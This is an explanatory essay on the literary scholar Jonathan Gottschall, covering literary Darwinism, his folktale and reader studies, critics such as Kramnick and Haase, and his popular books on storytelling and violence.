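# Jonathan Gottschall: literary Darwinist and writer on storytelling

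## Who is Jonathan Gottschall, and how did he come to literary Darwinism?

Jonathan Gottschall (born 1972) is an American literary scholar who writes about storytelling and violence. He trained in English at Binghamton University in New York State and spent his early career urging literature departments to adopt evolutionary theory and statistics. He then turned to books for general readers, the best known of which is *The Storytelling Animal* (2012). According to the *Profile of Jonathan Gottschall* on his website, he has written or edited eight books. In *Survival of the Fittest in the English Department*, a 2015 profile in The Chronicle of Higher Education, David Wescott described him as unusually prominent even though almost everyone in his discipline had ignored or condemned him.

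Gottschall became both prominent and unwelcome by championing literary Darwinism, the study of literature as a product of evolved human nature, which some practitioners call evolutionary literary criticism. They take most of their tools from evolutionary psychology, which tries to explain human thought and behaviour by the problems that natural selection shaped minds to solve. *Pride and Prejudice* is a favourite example, and one of them called it their "fruit fly". *The Literary Darwinists*, an article in The New York Times Magazine (Max, 2005), explained how they read it. In their reading, the women compete for high-status men, who could provide for children, and the men compete for the most attractive women, because youth and beauty are signs of fertility. Even Mrs Bennet, whom most critics have found merely silly, has a reason to obsess over weddings, because grandchildren would carry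 her genes.

Literary Darwinists also ask why people bother with fiction at all. Time spent on imaginary people could be spent finding food or a mate, so one might expect natural selection to have eliminated the habit. Many of them answer that storytelling is an adaptation, a trait that natural selection favoured because it helped its bearers survive or reproduce. The psychologist Steven Pinker, a friend of the movement, warned against mistaking the term for praise. Pinker (2007), in *Toward a Consilient Study of Literature*, borrowed two grim examples: a willingness to commit genocide may well be an adaptation, while the ability to read almost certainly is not. To show that a behaviour is an adaptation, one needs evidence from outside the behaviour itself that it would have helped our ancestors reproduce; showing that people enjoy it is not enough. A taste for sweets passes this test, since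 sugar provides energy and primates evolved among plants whose fruits were sometimes rich in it. Whether a taste for stories passes is much less clear, and Gottschall's own allies disagreed about it.

### What he was reacting against

Gottschall began graduate school in 1994, when the dominant approaches in English departments were known collectively as "Theory". The label covered followers of the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, the historian Michel Foucault and the philosopher Jacques Derrida, along with Marxist and feminist critics. Although these groups disagreed about a good deal, Gottschall argued in a review of a book by the literary Darwinist Joseph Carroll that they all shared a hard core of social constructivism, here meaning the view that culture rather than biology explains patterns such as gender roles in stories. These critics usually treated a text as the product of particular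 social conditions and asked how the writer's and reader's identities shaped it. Some saw science as one more form of language, or suspected scientists who claimed to speak for nature of asserting their own power.

He found this dispiriting. He had wanted to be a scholar because he thought scholars discovered things, but his professors told him that the odds of understanding anything were tiny. In *The Way We Live Our Lives in Stories*, a talk for the website Edge, Gottschall (2014) described the problem as one of method. Clever people with doctorates can tell different plausible stories about almost any literary question, and literary studies had no procedure for choosing between them. Scientists make up stories too, in the form of hypotheses, but they have ways of eliminating the bad ones.

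Nearly all these descriptions of Theory come from its opponents, so they deserve some skepticism. David Michelson, then a Binghamton graduate student and a supporter of the new school, conceded in *Reading Homo sapiens* that extreme constructivism is often caricatured. He wrote that moderate constructivists mostly worry about people calling some behaviour or institution "natural", especially in matters involving gender, race or violence. That worry is reasonable given the history of eugenics.

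Scholars had already published an evolutionary alternative. In 1975 the Harvard biologist E. O. Wilson applied evolutionary biology to human behaviour in *Sociobiology*, and in 1998 he published *Consilience*, whose title is his term for joining the sciences and humanities into one consistent body of knowledge. Carroll, an English professor at the University of Missouri at St. Louis, had read Darwin in the early 1990s and become convinced that Darwin's ideas were the key to understanding literature. His *Evolution and Literary Theory* (1995) became the founding text of literary Darwinism.

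### The *Iliad* and *The Naked Ape*

In 1996 Gottschall bought a used copy of *The Naked Ape* for 50 cents. In this 1967 bestseller, the zoologist Desmond Morris described human beings as he would any other primate. Gottschall was reading the *Iliad*, Homer's poem about the siege of Troy, for a seminar at the time. He had always found the poem terrible and beautiful, but now he also saw "a drama of naked apes", as he later wrote, with men strutting and fighting over rank, mates and goods. The vendettas, rapes and killings seemed to him to have a common logic.

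He proposed a seminar paper along these lines, but his professor discouraged him, and he wrote a Lacanian analysis instead, which he has since called his "great shame". He told Max that when he said "sociobiology" in class, his fellow students heard "eugenics" and "Hitler". According to Gottschall's account, as retold by Pinker, when he proposed a dissertation on the same theme he was free to invoke Freud and Lacan but not Darwin. This is Gottschall's side of the story, and nobody seems to have published the department's.

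He wrote the dissertation anyway, on Homer, male violence and evolution, in what Wescott calls "de facto exile" from the English department. None of his three committee members was an English professor. Zola Pavlovskis-Petit was a classicist, Haim Ofek an economist and David Sloan Wilson an evolutionary biologist who taught at Binghamton. Wilson was the main adviser, according to the short biography *Jonathan Gottschall* on the website Rorotoko. Gottschall received his PhD in 2000. In 2001 he published *Homer's Human Animal*, an article on ritual combat in the *Iliad*, in the journal *Philosophy and Literature*.

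### *The Rape of Troy*

Gottschall published the full argument in 2008 as *The Rape of Troy*, with Cambridge University Press. He treats Homer mainly as historical evidence. In the opening chapters he uses archaeology and classical scholarship to argue that the poems reflect, in exaggerated form, the society in which poets composed them. That society was poor and made up of small tribes under local chiefs, centuries after the rich palaces of Mycenaean Greece had fallen. Gottschall tries to explain why its men were violent.

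His answer starts from a theory by the biologist Robert Trivers. Females produce the larger sex cells and have to put far more time and energy into each child, while a male can father many children with little of either. Males therefore compete for females, and a few winners can have many children while other males have none. The intensity of the competition depends on the operational sex ratio, the number of available men for each available woman. If a community has 100 men and 100 women, and 20 powerful men keep three women each, that leaves 80 men and 40 women, or two men for every woman, even though the overall numbers are equal.

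Gottschall thinks something like this happened in Homer's Greece. Chiefs took captured women as slaves and concubines, which concentrated women in the households of the strong. He argues, partly from studies of grave sites, that girls also died young more often than boys, through neglect or killing, because communities at war preferred sons. In the poems, the Greeks besiege Troy over Helen, Achilles and Agamemnon fall out over the captive Briseis, Odysseus slaughters the men who court his wife, and the fall of Troy ends in the mass rape and enslavement that give the book its title. Classicists had usually said that such men fought for honour, power or wealth. Gottschall replies that they sought these as a means of gaining access to women.

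Gottschall also explains why nobody could stop fighting. In a dangerous world a woman does well to choose an aggressive man who can protect her, and such choices help keep it dangerous. A tribe that raises more sons to defend itself makes women scarcer, which gives its men more to fight about, but a tribe that raises fewer is more vulnerable to its neighbours. Gottschall compares this to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a problem in game theory in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither attacked. Homer's heroes blamed fate and the gods for wars they regretted but kept fighting, and Gottschall thinks this was not an irrational way to describe their predicament.

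John Holmes of the University of Reading reviewed the book for the British Society for Literature and Science in *Evolutionary Criticism and Epic Poetry* (2010). He found it mostly cogent as historical anthropology but weak as criticism. He thought the chapter on women was the weakest, because Homer has few female characters and Gottschall uses Helen and Penelope, who are highly exceptional, and the goddesses Hera and Aphrodite to generalise about what ordinary women wanted. Holmes also complained that the book leaves out cooperation, as Gottschall admits. He asked why, if men fight over women, thousands of Greeks unite to recover one man's wife. Gottschall can partly answer this, since ordinary soldiers could hope for captives of their own when the city fell. His theory is less able to explain another puzzle Holmes raised, which is why Odysseus keeps longing for his wife when he has attractive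 alternatives.

In *Dynamic Ecologies and the Biological Bases of Violence*, Atytallai (2014) admired the book but objected that it passed too quickly over reductionism, the worry that a biological account crowds out the reasons people actually have. When we ask why a warrior killed a man and raped his wife, we usually want to know his motive, which may have been only revenge. Saying that he did it to secure a reproductive advantage gives an explanation at a different level. Gottschall does say that evolutionary explanations complement other kinds and cannot replace them, but Atytallai's complaint that he never shows how the levels fit together seems fair.

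### *The Literary Animal*

Three years before *The Rape of Troy* came out, Gottschall and David Sloan Wilson edited the first scholarly anthology of literary Darwinism. *The Literary Animal* (2005) was based on the premises that evolution has given human minds universal tendencies, that science can map them, and that they show in how people write and interpret literature. The editors asked what literature is about, what it is for, and what it would mean to study it scientifically. They promised that an evolutionary approach would add to the existing ones without making them obsolete. By Wescott's count, about 20 publishers rejected the book before Northwestern University Press accepted it. Max, writing at the time, put the number at more than a dozen.

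E. O. Wilson wrote one of the two forewords. He argued that a web of verifiable causes either connects the sciences and the humanities or does not, and that if scholars can tie literature to its biological roots, "it will be one of the great events of intellectual history." The critic Frederick Crews, who wrote the other foreword, was friendlier to the project's scientific spirit than to the idea that evolution alone could supply what criticism needed. The novelist Ian McEwan contributed a chapter on the human nature that lets readers understand stories from distant times and places.

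The twelve chapters offered differing views. David Sloan Wilson proposed a middle position that he called "evolutionary social constructivism". He suggested that stories serve some of the same functions as genes: people try them out as guides to action, keep the ones that succeed and pass them on. Pinker thought this analogy sterile because genes mutate blindly, while storytellers shape their stories anticipating how listeners will react. Carroll used part of his chapter to attack two founders of evolutionary psychology, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, for playing down general intelligence, before turning to *Pride and Prejudice*.

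The contributors disagreed even more about the purpose of fiction. Brian Boyd, a Nabokov scholar, argued that art evolved to hold attention and bind groups together. The psychologist Daniel Nettle compared drama to gossip about people who do not exist, a pleasure that could be a by-product of our interest in real neighbours. Michelle Scalise Sugiyama, a literary scholar, thought that stories let people gather information and rehearse strategies for dealing with conflict. Pinker's most awkward question for all of them was whether evolutionary theory might one day explain why people love fiction but still give a critic nothing new to say about a particular novel.

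In his own chapter, Gottschall tested a claim from feminist criticism that European fairy tales reflect the arbitrary gender norms of Western patriarchy. He used content analysis, in which readers or software count defined features across many texts so that the totals can be compared. His sample of tales from societies around the world numbered 658 according to Pinker and 1,440 according to Michelson. Active male heroes, young and beautiful heroines and older female villains turned up well beyond Europe. That counts against a purely Western cause, though a pattern can be worldwide without being innate. Asked why anyone should bring literature into what was really social science, Gottschall told Max that literature offers data that is "fast, inexhaustible, cross-cultural and cheap."

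Max's article appeared on 6 November 2005, a month before the anthology was due. Gottschall remembers thinking the article would "blow it open". It brought the school to a large public, but the coverage was cooler than he may have hoped. Max counted only about 30 declared adherents in academia and reported their claim that no acknowledged member had ever won tenure in the United States. He enjoyed their readings but found them flimsy. He thought the approach suited big social novels and had little to offer on tone or unreliable narrators. Even David Sloan Wilson seemed to find such readings incomplete, asking where the rest of the pie was.

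### His posts

Max also reported that Gottschall was unemployed, though he had taught before. Popular Science's *Rape Results In More Pregnancies Than Consensual Sex, Not Fewer* places him at St. Lawrence University in 2003. The bookseller Schweitzer's listing for *The Literary Animal* carries an author note that still describes him as teaching there, perhaps because the publisher wrote it before the job ended.

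By 2008 Gottschall was at Washington & Jefferson College, a small liberal-arts college south of Pittsburgh. The author note for *The Rape of Troy* on the bookseller Fishpond's site lists him as an Adjunct Assistant Professor of English, a contract position, usually with low pay and no prospect of tenure. According to Wescott, from 2009 to 2012 Gottschall's own earnings came from adjunct teaching, a small book contract and occasional speaking engagements, and his search for a permanent post failed. By July 2014 his title was Distinguished Research Fellow in the English Department. When Wescott visited in 2015, the fellowship came with library access but no salary or teaching. Gottschall's website still lists him as a Distinguished Fellow in the department.

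## What did his research find, and why did English departments reject it?

Gottschall wanted a way to choose between critics' plausible accounts of literature, so he looked for questions he could answer by counting. He expected historians, theorists and critics to keep working on the questions that counting could not answer. Hardly anyone had tried using numbers in the humanities, so he dismissed the claim that they could not work there, comparing it to ruling out a trip to the moon because nobody had been there yet.

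### Counting heroines

In his fairy-tale study in *The Literary Animal*, Gottschall examined how tales portray heroes and heroines and asked why female characters seem to be scarcer than male ones. If Western patriarchy was the cause, a culturally diverse sample should "reveal diverse gender patterns" (quoted in New Savanna's *Why are there so many male characters in folktales?*, 2021), and at least some cultures' tales should lack the imbalance.

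His 658 tales came from 48 culture areas, an average of about 14 per area. In his 2014 talk he recalled a far larger collection, perhaps because he was combining several studies. In *The Heroine with a Thousand Faces*, Gottschall (2008) credits 15 other people with contributing to the research. He has described recruiting teams of students, who found collections in libraries and laboriously scanned them. Readers then recorded each tale's main character and the number of male and female characters. A computer separately counted the male and female pronouns.

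Using both measures helps because they go wrong in different ways. A reader who expects heroes may see a hero where another reader would see a heroine. A computer that counts pronouns avoids this bias, but it counts every "she", whether the word refers to a heroine or to a cow that the narrator keeps mentioning. Pronoun counts are also less reliable in tales translated from languages such as Turkish and Finnish, which use one word for both "he" and "she", so the English translator has to choose.

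By both measures, male characters outnumbered female ones around the world, and the team found no culture where the two were equal or where women led more often. Gottschall was surprised to find that the tales linked the search for a suitable spouse with male and female characters equally. Pinker was not surprised, because surveys by the psychologist David Buss show that men and women want to marry about equally. The method deserves credit for producing a result Gottschall did not expect, but it is less reassuring that evolutionary psychology could accommodate that result so easily.

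A feminist critic could accept this result, drop the word "Western" and keep the rest of the theory, since men have held more power than women in many societies, and those societies' tales may reflect that. To separate this explanation from an evolutionary one, researchers would need to know whether the gap narrows where women have more power, which a worldwide average doesn't show. LSE's *Folklore a window into the past* (2021) describes a later project that comes closer to this by using a catalogue of folklore to study how attitudes towards women vary between cultures.

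### Who wrote the tales down?

The imbalance might also come partly from the people who collected the tales. This concern became most serious with a companion study of beauty, which Gottschall and several co-authors published in the journal *Human Nature* in 2008. They counted references to male and female attractiveness in 90 folktale collections from 13 cultural areas. Across those areas, tellers were much more likely to comment on the looks of female characters. But Westerners, usually men, had collected, edited, translated or retold about 60 per cent of the collections, mostly when European empires were at their height.

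Gottschall's team disclosed this and spent four pages on the study's limitations, but Donald Haase, in *Decolonizing Fairy-Tale Studies*, thought they had then gone ahead as if these problems hardly mattered. He objected to treating a printed English text as the voice of a traditional society, not to statistics or to literary Darwinism in general. In British India, for example, a tale passed from a storyteller through an Indian assistant, whose work usually went unacknowledged, to a British editor who prepared it for European readers. Gottschall had recommended folktales as cheap data, and Haase replied that with cheap data "you often get what you pay for." The sample also included Richard Burton's *Arabian Nights*, in which Burton played up whatever might titillate the Victorians. Gottschall's team dated it to 1850, about 35 years too early, apparently copying an error from the website that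 hosted the text.

A bias in a few collections would not produce the same result in 13 areas, but one shared by most of the collectors could, and as Victorian gentlemen they had much in common. *What Happened to the Heroines in Folktales?* (Ragan, 2009) tested whether the results change with the sex of the people who handled the tales. It compared the gender of the protagonists in a random selection of 1,601 published folktales with that of the editors, collectors and storytellers. Kathleen Ragan concluded that her results upheld feminist objections to supposedly impartial studies, and that scholars who ignored gender when compiling their data had compromised their analyses. Gottschall responded in the same journal, and Ragan replied. Her result does not support the Western-only explanation, but it means that the size of the imbalance in print is a poor guide to its size in the stories people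 told.

Gottschall used folktales again in a study of romantic love with Marcus Nordlund, a literary scholar. According to Pinker, literary intellectuals held as dogma that romantic love is a late social construction. If they were right, the traditional tales of many cultures should lack love stories. The Chronicle of Higher Education summarized the two men's answer to whether romantic love is a literary universal as "Signs point to yes." Looking for love stories is a less demanding test than counting heroines, because a culture needs only some convincing love stories to pass. It is also more vulnerable to Haase's objection, since a translator with romantic tastes could easily turn an arranged match into a love match.

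### Asking the readers

For his other large project, Gottschall surveyed readers of British novels with Carroll and two psychologists, John Johnson and Daniel Kruger, so the data did not depend on collectors or translators. They published the results in the book *Graphing Jane Austen*. Gottschall complained that critics who study how people respond to literature had mostly relied on armchair speculation. His team asked avid readers instead, and he later recalled surveying "maybe 600 people."

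The survey bears on the theory that meaning lies with the individual reader, which students often hear as the slogan "the author is dead". According to this theory, authors have little control over what their books mean, and readers' responses depend heavily on sex, age and background. Gottschall's team did find such differences, but its main finding was that readers liked the same characters, hated the same ones and had much the same idea of what was going on.

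This is good evidence against the claim that responses are mostly idiosyncratic, but weaker evidence that authors control them. Avid readers of classic novels have probably had similar educations, and may agree because they learned to read in the same way. Agreement about characters also doesn't settle what most critics argue about. Two people can both find Mr Collins ridiculous and still disagree about whether *Pride and Prejudice* endorses the marriage market or mocks it.

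Some critics complained more bluntly that this kind of research was unnecessary. The Smart Set's *Unnatural Selection* described Gottschall's paper on whether beautiful characters are good ones as typical of a school that tells us, at great length, "things that we don't really need to know." Gottschall's answer, at least for the survey, was that most academics in the humanities would have bet against the result, even though it may sound like common sense.

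### A call for upheaval

In 2008 Gottschall collected the folktale studies in *Literature, Science, and a New Humanities*, which he opened with a manifesto. He diagnosed a "thick malaise" in the humanities and accused literary scholars of "moral vanity" and "contempt for reality". Without upheaval, he argued, the field would drift into irrelevance and die. Carroll admired the book as a proof of concept. He said that in the 1990s evolutionary criticism had been a broad programme that nobody knew how to put into practice, and now Gottschall was tagging and counting words.

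In practice, Gottschall wanted milder changes than the manifesto suggests. When asked in 2014 to design an English department, he kept the great authors, criticism and even literary theory, and added courses in psychology, statistics and research methods. But in 2008 he had told an interviewer, "I'm not quite calling for total disciplinary annihilation and genocide." Haase opened his paper with that remark and was not much reassured by the words "not quite".

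### The argument with Kramnick

Most English professors ignored all this. Jonathan Kramnick, then at Rutgers University, thought it odd not to engage with work that so many people outside the discipline found exciting, and he responded in the journal *Critical Inquiry* with *Against Literary Darwinism* (2011). He first argued that literary Darwinists told their colleagues to catch up with the science but offered them one disputed school of evolutionary psychology. That school divides the mind into many specialised modules, each of which evolved to solve a problem that hunter-gatherers faced in the Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago. Kramnick cited biologists who considered this a fringe position. They pointed out that human evolution did not stop in the Pleistocene; tolerance for milk, for instance, evolved alongside dairying.

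He then granted the science for the sake of argument and asked what storytelling could have been an adaptation for. He thought literary Darwinists could not agree on an answer because nobody knows what stories people told in the Pleistocene. He also argued that simpler abilities would serve the purposes they proposed for storytelling. For example, our ancestors could consider what might be in the next valley with a conditional sentence and did not need a plot. It seemed to him more likely that people make stories using abilities that evolved for other purposes, if they evolved for any purpose at all.

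His comparison with clothing and cooking matters most for the folktale studies. People nearly everywhere wear clothes and cook, probably because they keep meeting the same problems and finding the same solutions. So even a perfect sample, free of the influence of Victorian gentlemen, would not have shown that the pattern Gottschall found was part of human nature.

Kramnick also thought literary Darwinists had little to say about literature as literature, since they looked for mate choice in Austen and jealousy in Shakespeare but passed over how the works are put together. He noted that Gottschall's two chapters on folk and fairy tales never mention Vladimir Propp, the Russian folklorist who had broken fairy-tale plots down into a sequence of standard parts. Angus Fletcher later summarized Kramnick's case against literary Darwinism as two problems, that "it isn't literary and it isn't Darwinism"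 (quoted in New Savanna's *Ethical Criticism and “Darwinian” Literary Study*, 2016).

In 2012 *Critical Inquiry* printed six responses, which ranged from hostile to accepting. In *An Open Letter to Jonathan Kramnick*, Carroll (2012) accused Kramnick of attacking a straw man by assuming that an adaptation must be a module, fast and automatic like eyesight. Biologists also recognise flexible adaptations. Carroll had been criticising the modular picture of the mind since 1998, and he thought that literature was adaptive because it helps people think flexibly. He knew of no literary Darwinist who believed in a "literature module" or denied that history shapes books.

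Carroll was right that Kramnick had blurred his position with other people's. But the philosopher Denis Dutton had already compared all the arts to language, the favourite example of a module, so Kramnick did not invent the comparison. Even a flexible adaptation must have helped our ancestors reproduce, and a vaguer benefit is, if anything, harder to test. Carroll therefore avoided one objection but made his position more vulnerable to another. Neither man's argument much affects the survey of novel readers, whose results would stand whether or not stories are an adaptation.

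G. Gabrielle Starr of New York University, who had used cognitive science in her own criticism, had narrower doubts. In her reply, *Evolved Reading and the Science of Literary Study* (2012), she agreed with Carroll that literary scholars relied on theories of mind, such as psychoanalysis, that psychologists had mostly abandoned. But she questioned whether his and Gottschall's criticisms of Theory were valid, and said that literary scholars had moved beyond it anyway. She later told the Chronicle that scholars could use evolution fruitfully "without treating it as the key to all mythologies", a joking reference to the book that a scholar in *Middlemarch* wastes his life on.

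In *Forms and Explanations*, Kramnick answered his critics by pointing to the curiosity literary scholars had recently shown about quantitative and empirical methods. Karín Lesnik-Oberstein, in *The object of neuroscience and literary studies* (2016), thought Kramnick had surrendered. She complained that both sides took the authority of science for granted and left out deconstruction, the approach associated with Derrida. Another respondent, Blakey Vermeule of Stanford, had called psychoanalysis "laughable" as an account of the mind. So hardly anyone in the most prominent debate about Gottschall's movement was defending the kind of Theory he had set out to overthrow.

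### The job search

None of this helped Gottschall find a stable academic post. In roughly a decade of looking, he had one formal interview, in about 2008, and it did not go well. Pinker and E. O. Wilson praised his books, but he noted that they do not hire for English departments. He told the Chronicle that becoming a scholar had been the great ambition of his life and that he had been "quite heartbroken" for a while.

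By then he blamed his own side as much as his opponents. He said there had been "too much anger, swagger, confrontation", and that telling everyone to become a literary Darwinist had been a bad idea, not just a bad strategy. In 2013 he published an article in the journal *Scientific Study of Literature* titled "Toward Consilience, Not Literary Darwinism". The distinction fits his own research, because one can count heroines or survey novel readers without holding any view about natural selection. A department that disliked evolutionary psychology could still have taught the methods. But on the same day that he expressed these regrets, he also said that the rejection suggested "a certain closed-mindedness" in the humanities.

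Pinker put nearly all the blame there. He thought ideological extremism and hostility to the idea of truth had distorted many humanities programmes, and he doubted that Gottschall had done anything terribly wrong: "The play was a success, the audience was a failure." This explanation fits the classmates who heard "Hitler" when Gottschall said "sociobiology", but not Starr or Kramnick, who both wanted literary scholars to learn from the sciences of mind. It also doesn't fit William Deresiewicz, who criticised the movement in *Adaptation*, published in The Nation, but deplored the "baleful reign" of Theory as strongly as the Darwinists did.

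Kramnick attributed the rejection to literary Darwinists' lack of respect for the ways literary scholars explain things, such as close reading, historical context and argument with other critics. He said they wanted to junk all that and concentrate on scientific themes. Gottschall conceded a good part of this when he admitted that his early idea of literary studies was too narrow.

It is hard to say how much any of these explanations accounts for Gottschall's failure to get a job. Posts in English were scarce for everyone, and Kramnick, in *The Living Practice of Criticism*, has since written of their "frightening disappearance". Kramnick's own explanation also fits the scholars who argued with literary Darwinism better than the many who never did. He told the Chronicle that his two articles on it had brought him more email than anything else he had written, much of it from people thanking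 him for saving them the trouble.

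## What do his books for general readers argue, and do the arguments hold?

Gottschall's 2008 manifesto isolated him in his field, so he repeated many of its points in a friendlier book for a wider public, *The Storytelling Animal* (2012), which was a finalist for the Los Angeles Times Book Prize. In 2014 he said that the friendlier approach seemed to have worked better than calling for a revolution.

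In *The Storytelling Animal*, an interview for Scientific American, Gottschall told Maria Konnikova that the idea came to him on a highway, when a country song about a girl growing up and leaving her father made him cry so hard that he had to pull over. He wanted to know how "the fake struggles of fake people" could have such power.

### *The Storytelling Animal*

Literary Darwinists had argued for years about why a habit as time-consuming as storytelling would survive natural selection. Gottschall made it look even more time-consuming by counting almost everything as story, including children's make-believe, religious myths, pro wrestling, dreams and daydreams. He told PBS that people watch television for four hours a day and spend about eight more daydreaming. He has also estimated that they dream for two hours a night.

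The total is startling, but more than half of it is daydreaming, which mostly fills moments when people have nothing urgent to do. That weakens the puzzle, because a hunter who daydreams on the walk home loses much less than one who skips the hunt to hear a story.

Gottschall didn't claim to have solved the puzzle. He compared storytelling to the hand, which people use to grab, signal, caress and punch. Michael Bérubé, a literature professor at Penn State, quoted the book's version of this comparison in his 2012 review for American Scientist. Some elements of storytelling may be adaptations, like the pinch of finger and thumb. Others may be by-products, like the freckles on the back of the hand, and others may have uses that evolution didn't shape them for, like fingers on a piano. This position is sensible given how little evidence there was, but hardly any finding could refute it. Gottschall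 argued in detail for only one function of storytelling, and that argument is more testable.

According to the simulation hypothesis of fiction, the function of stories is to let people practice dealing with life's problems at little risk. In his summary of the book for Rorotoko, Gottschall called stories "the flight simulators of human life". A reader can find out what it is like to confront a dangerous man or seduce someone's spouse without risking death, as the hero does.

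He argued for this from the form that stories take. He found that stories everywhere are about a character trying to solve a problem, a pattern he calls the universal grammar of stories. He also found that nobody tells tales of a paradise where nothing goes wrong, though one might expect many if people told stories purely for pleasure. He saw the same preoccupation with trouble in dreams and children's play. A training device would need trouble, since a pilot learns little from a calm flight. He admitted exceptions such as James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*, but said that people read such books when their professors force them to.

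Stories may be full of trouble for other reasons, though. If people evolved to notice threats and keep track of their neighbours' quarrels, invented threats and quarrels would hold their attention whether or not they learned anything. This explanation is close to Daniel Nettle's comparison of drama to gossip, and it predicts much the same stories as Gottschall's. A flight simulator also works because the pilot can steer it and see what happens, whereas a reader of *Anna Karenina* can't change what Anna does. Reading is more like watching somebody else fly, and though people may learn from that too, Gottschall needed evidence that they do.

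### Does fiction improve empathy?

In 2014 Gottschall said that working through the social dilemmas in fiction seems to enhance people's social skills, emotional intelligence and empathy. This looked reasonable at the time. The psychologists Raymond Mar and Keith Oatley had proposed a similar simulation model in 2008, and in 2013 the journal *Science* published experiments in which reading literary fiction improved people's scores on tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and feel. In one common test of this kind, people look at a photograph of someone's eyes and choose the word that best describes the person's state of mind.

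Several later studies failed to find the effect. Wimmer, Currie and colleagues (2024) pooled 70 experiments with about 11,000 participants in *Cognitive Effects and Correlates of Reading Fiction*. Reading fiction raised scores by 0.14 standard deviations overall (Hedges' *g*), with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.21. At that size, the average fiction reader would outscore about 56 per cent of the comparison group, against 50 per cent if fiction had no effect.

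The effects on empathy (0.16) and on working out mental states (0.15) were similar. But when the comparison group read nonfiction, which is the fairer test of a theory about fiction, the overall advantage fell to 0.10. The team found no reliable effect on moral thinking or on judgements about outsiders.

A newer analysis, Chang's *Empathy and perspective-taking in literary fiction* (2026), is slightly more favourable. It estimated the effect at 0.23, but from only 12 studies, a few of which used texts meant to encourage kindness. Chang also noted that recent studies with plans registered in advance tended to find weaker effects or none.

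Most of these experiments are a poor test of the flight-simulator idea, because participants read one short text and answered questions soon afterwards. A small gain may only mean that the story had prompted them to think about people. A simulator should work through repeated practice, so lifetime reading is more relevant. In a second analysis, of 114 studies, Wimmer and colleagues found that people who had read more fiction did somewhat better on a range of mental tests. The correlation was 0.16, so reading accounted statistically for less than 3 per cent of the variation in scores. It was strongest for verbal ability, so part of the explanation may be that people who are good with words read more novels.

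In an experiment with a longer reading task, Wimmer, Currie and colleagues (2022) gave 104 people a whole book to read over seven days and tested them before, after and a week later. The three reading groups did not diverge in social or moral cognition.

Gottschall also told Konnikova that television, films and video games could bring the same benefits as books, because they use the same old patterns. The few experiments that compared reading with watching suggest otherwise. People who read fiction outscored people who watched it by 0.31, a larger gap than the one between fiction readers and people who read nothing. If the story itself produced the benefits, watching it should have helped about as much.

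This result strengthens Bérubé's main complaint. He thought Gottschall's idea of story was so broad that Gottschall could say little about how oral tales differ from written ones, or books from films. In his view, the book therefore offered no significant insight "into the workings of any particular story." He also asked how Gottschall had improved on older critics such as Matthew Arnold, who had given literature a moral role long before brain scanners existed. Gottschall could reply that he was trying to explain why people seek out stories, not to interpret novels. But if reading and watching have different effects, his explanation has to account for the difference.

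### *The Professor in the Cage*

His next book, *The Professor in the Cage* (2015), began when a mixed martial arts gym opened across the street from his office. Gottschall was approaching forty, out of shape and unhappy as an adjunct. He joined the gym and, according to his publisher, had his cage fight after almost two years of training. In the book, he uses the experience to ask why men fight and why so many decent people like to watch.

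He set out to learn about human violence and became more interested in how people restrain it. His central idea is the "monkey dance", a ritual in which men contest rank. Two men stare, trade insults, step closer and shove, and at each stage one of them can back down. Gottschall saw duels, combat sports and playground scuffles as rituals of the same kind. They have rules that both sides understand, and they settle who ranks above whom, usually with less harm than an unrestricted fight. He concluded that these rituals protect people from worse violence.

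This argument has some merit, because a cage fight, unlike a stabbing, has a referee and a way to surrender. But his conclusion depends on rituals replacing worse violence, and they may sometimes add to it. Two gentlemen who would never have ambushed each other could still die in a duel, because refusing a challenge would have ruined their reputations. A memoir of a gym can't show which effect is larger. That would require comparing similar societies with and without duelling, or one society before and after a ban.

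The *Iliad*, the poem that started Gottschall's career, contains a good counterexample. Paris and Menelaus agree to settle the war by single combat, but a goddess carries Paris off when he is losing. An archer then breaks the truce, and the fighting goes on for another twenty books.

### *The Story Paradox*

Gottschall was already worried about harmful stories in 2012, when he discussed the possibility that a Wagner opera about a heroic leader had helped to shape the teenage Hitler. By 2021 this worry had become his main subject. The page for *The Story Paradox* on his website describes "a mind-disordering story" as the "master factor" behind environmental destruction, demagogues and war.

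His argument starts from his earlier survey on Victorian novels. *The Universal Structure of Storytelling* (Gottschall, 2021), an excerpt from the book, explains that respondents rated the characters as if they were real people. Heroes and their friends mostly cooperated for the common good, while villains and their friends wanted to dominate others for selfish ends. Many readers were astonished that scientists would publish anything so obvious, but Gottschall thought the finding still needed explaining.

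Gottschall found an explanation in the work of the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who had described hunter-gatherer bands as strongly egalitarian. Members were supposed to share, avoid showing off and do nothing to split the group. A villain is the kind of person such a band would have feared most, a bully who puts himself first. Gottschall suggested that stories reflect and reinforce this old morality, which would have helped bands hold together. He therefore added a second element to his universal grammar. A story needs a problem, and it also judges the people who cause the problem and those who try to solve it.

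Gottschall cited research by the primatologist Robin Dunbar and others to show that stories bind groups. Dunbar found that people felt closer to those around them after watching an emotional film. In fieldwork among the Agta, a hunter-gatherer people, Daniel Smith and colleagues found that bands with strong storytellers worked together better. The Agta finding is suggestive, but cooperation could instead lead to better storytelling if people in a friendly camp have more time and reason to tell stories.

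But a story that unites a group also gives it somebody to unite against. In Gottschall's words, "to proliferate narratives is to proliferate villains." When a storyteller makes us feel for a victim, we start to want the person responsible to suffer. Gottschall cited studies in which people enjoyed stories more when offenders were punished than when they were forgiven, and he therefore called stories moralistic rather than moral. Hitler's *Mein Kampf* has the same structure as a nursery tale, with Jews as the villains. Thomas Dixon's novel *The Clansman*, which helped to popularise the Ku Klux Klan, gives that role to black people.

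This is a better account of empathy than the one in his 2012 book, because it considers who receives the empathy. It also fits experiments in which reading fiction didn't reliably improve judgements about outsiders. But if stories were as dangerous as he says, one might expect fiction to make such judgements worse, and those experiments didn't find that it reliably did.

Generalising from Victorian novels to all stories is also a big step. Gottschall admits that these novels have a reputation for priggishness. The *Iliad* fits much less well, because its hero, Achilles, puts his own honour first and lets his comrades die, while Hector, the enemy champion, fights to protect his city.

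The claim about a master factor is weaker still. If every ideology, grievance and news report counts as a story, then stories lie behind every peace movement as well as every war. Inside Higher Ed called storytellers "a very broad category of suspects". Gottschall also thinks people have always told the same stories for the same reasons, and something that never changes can't explain why a society becomes more divided. He does say new technology spreads stories faster, but then the technology explains the change.

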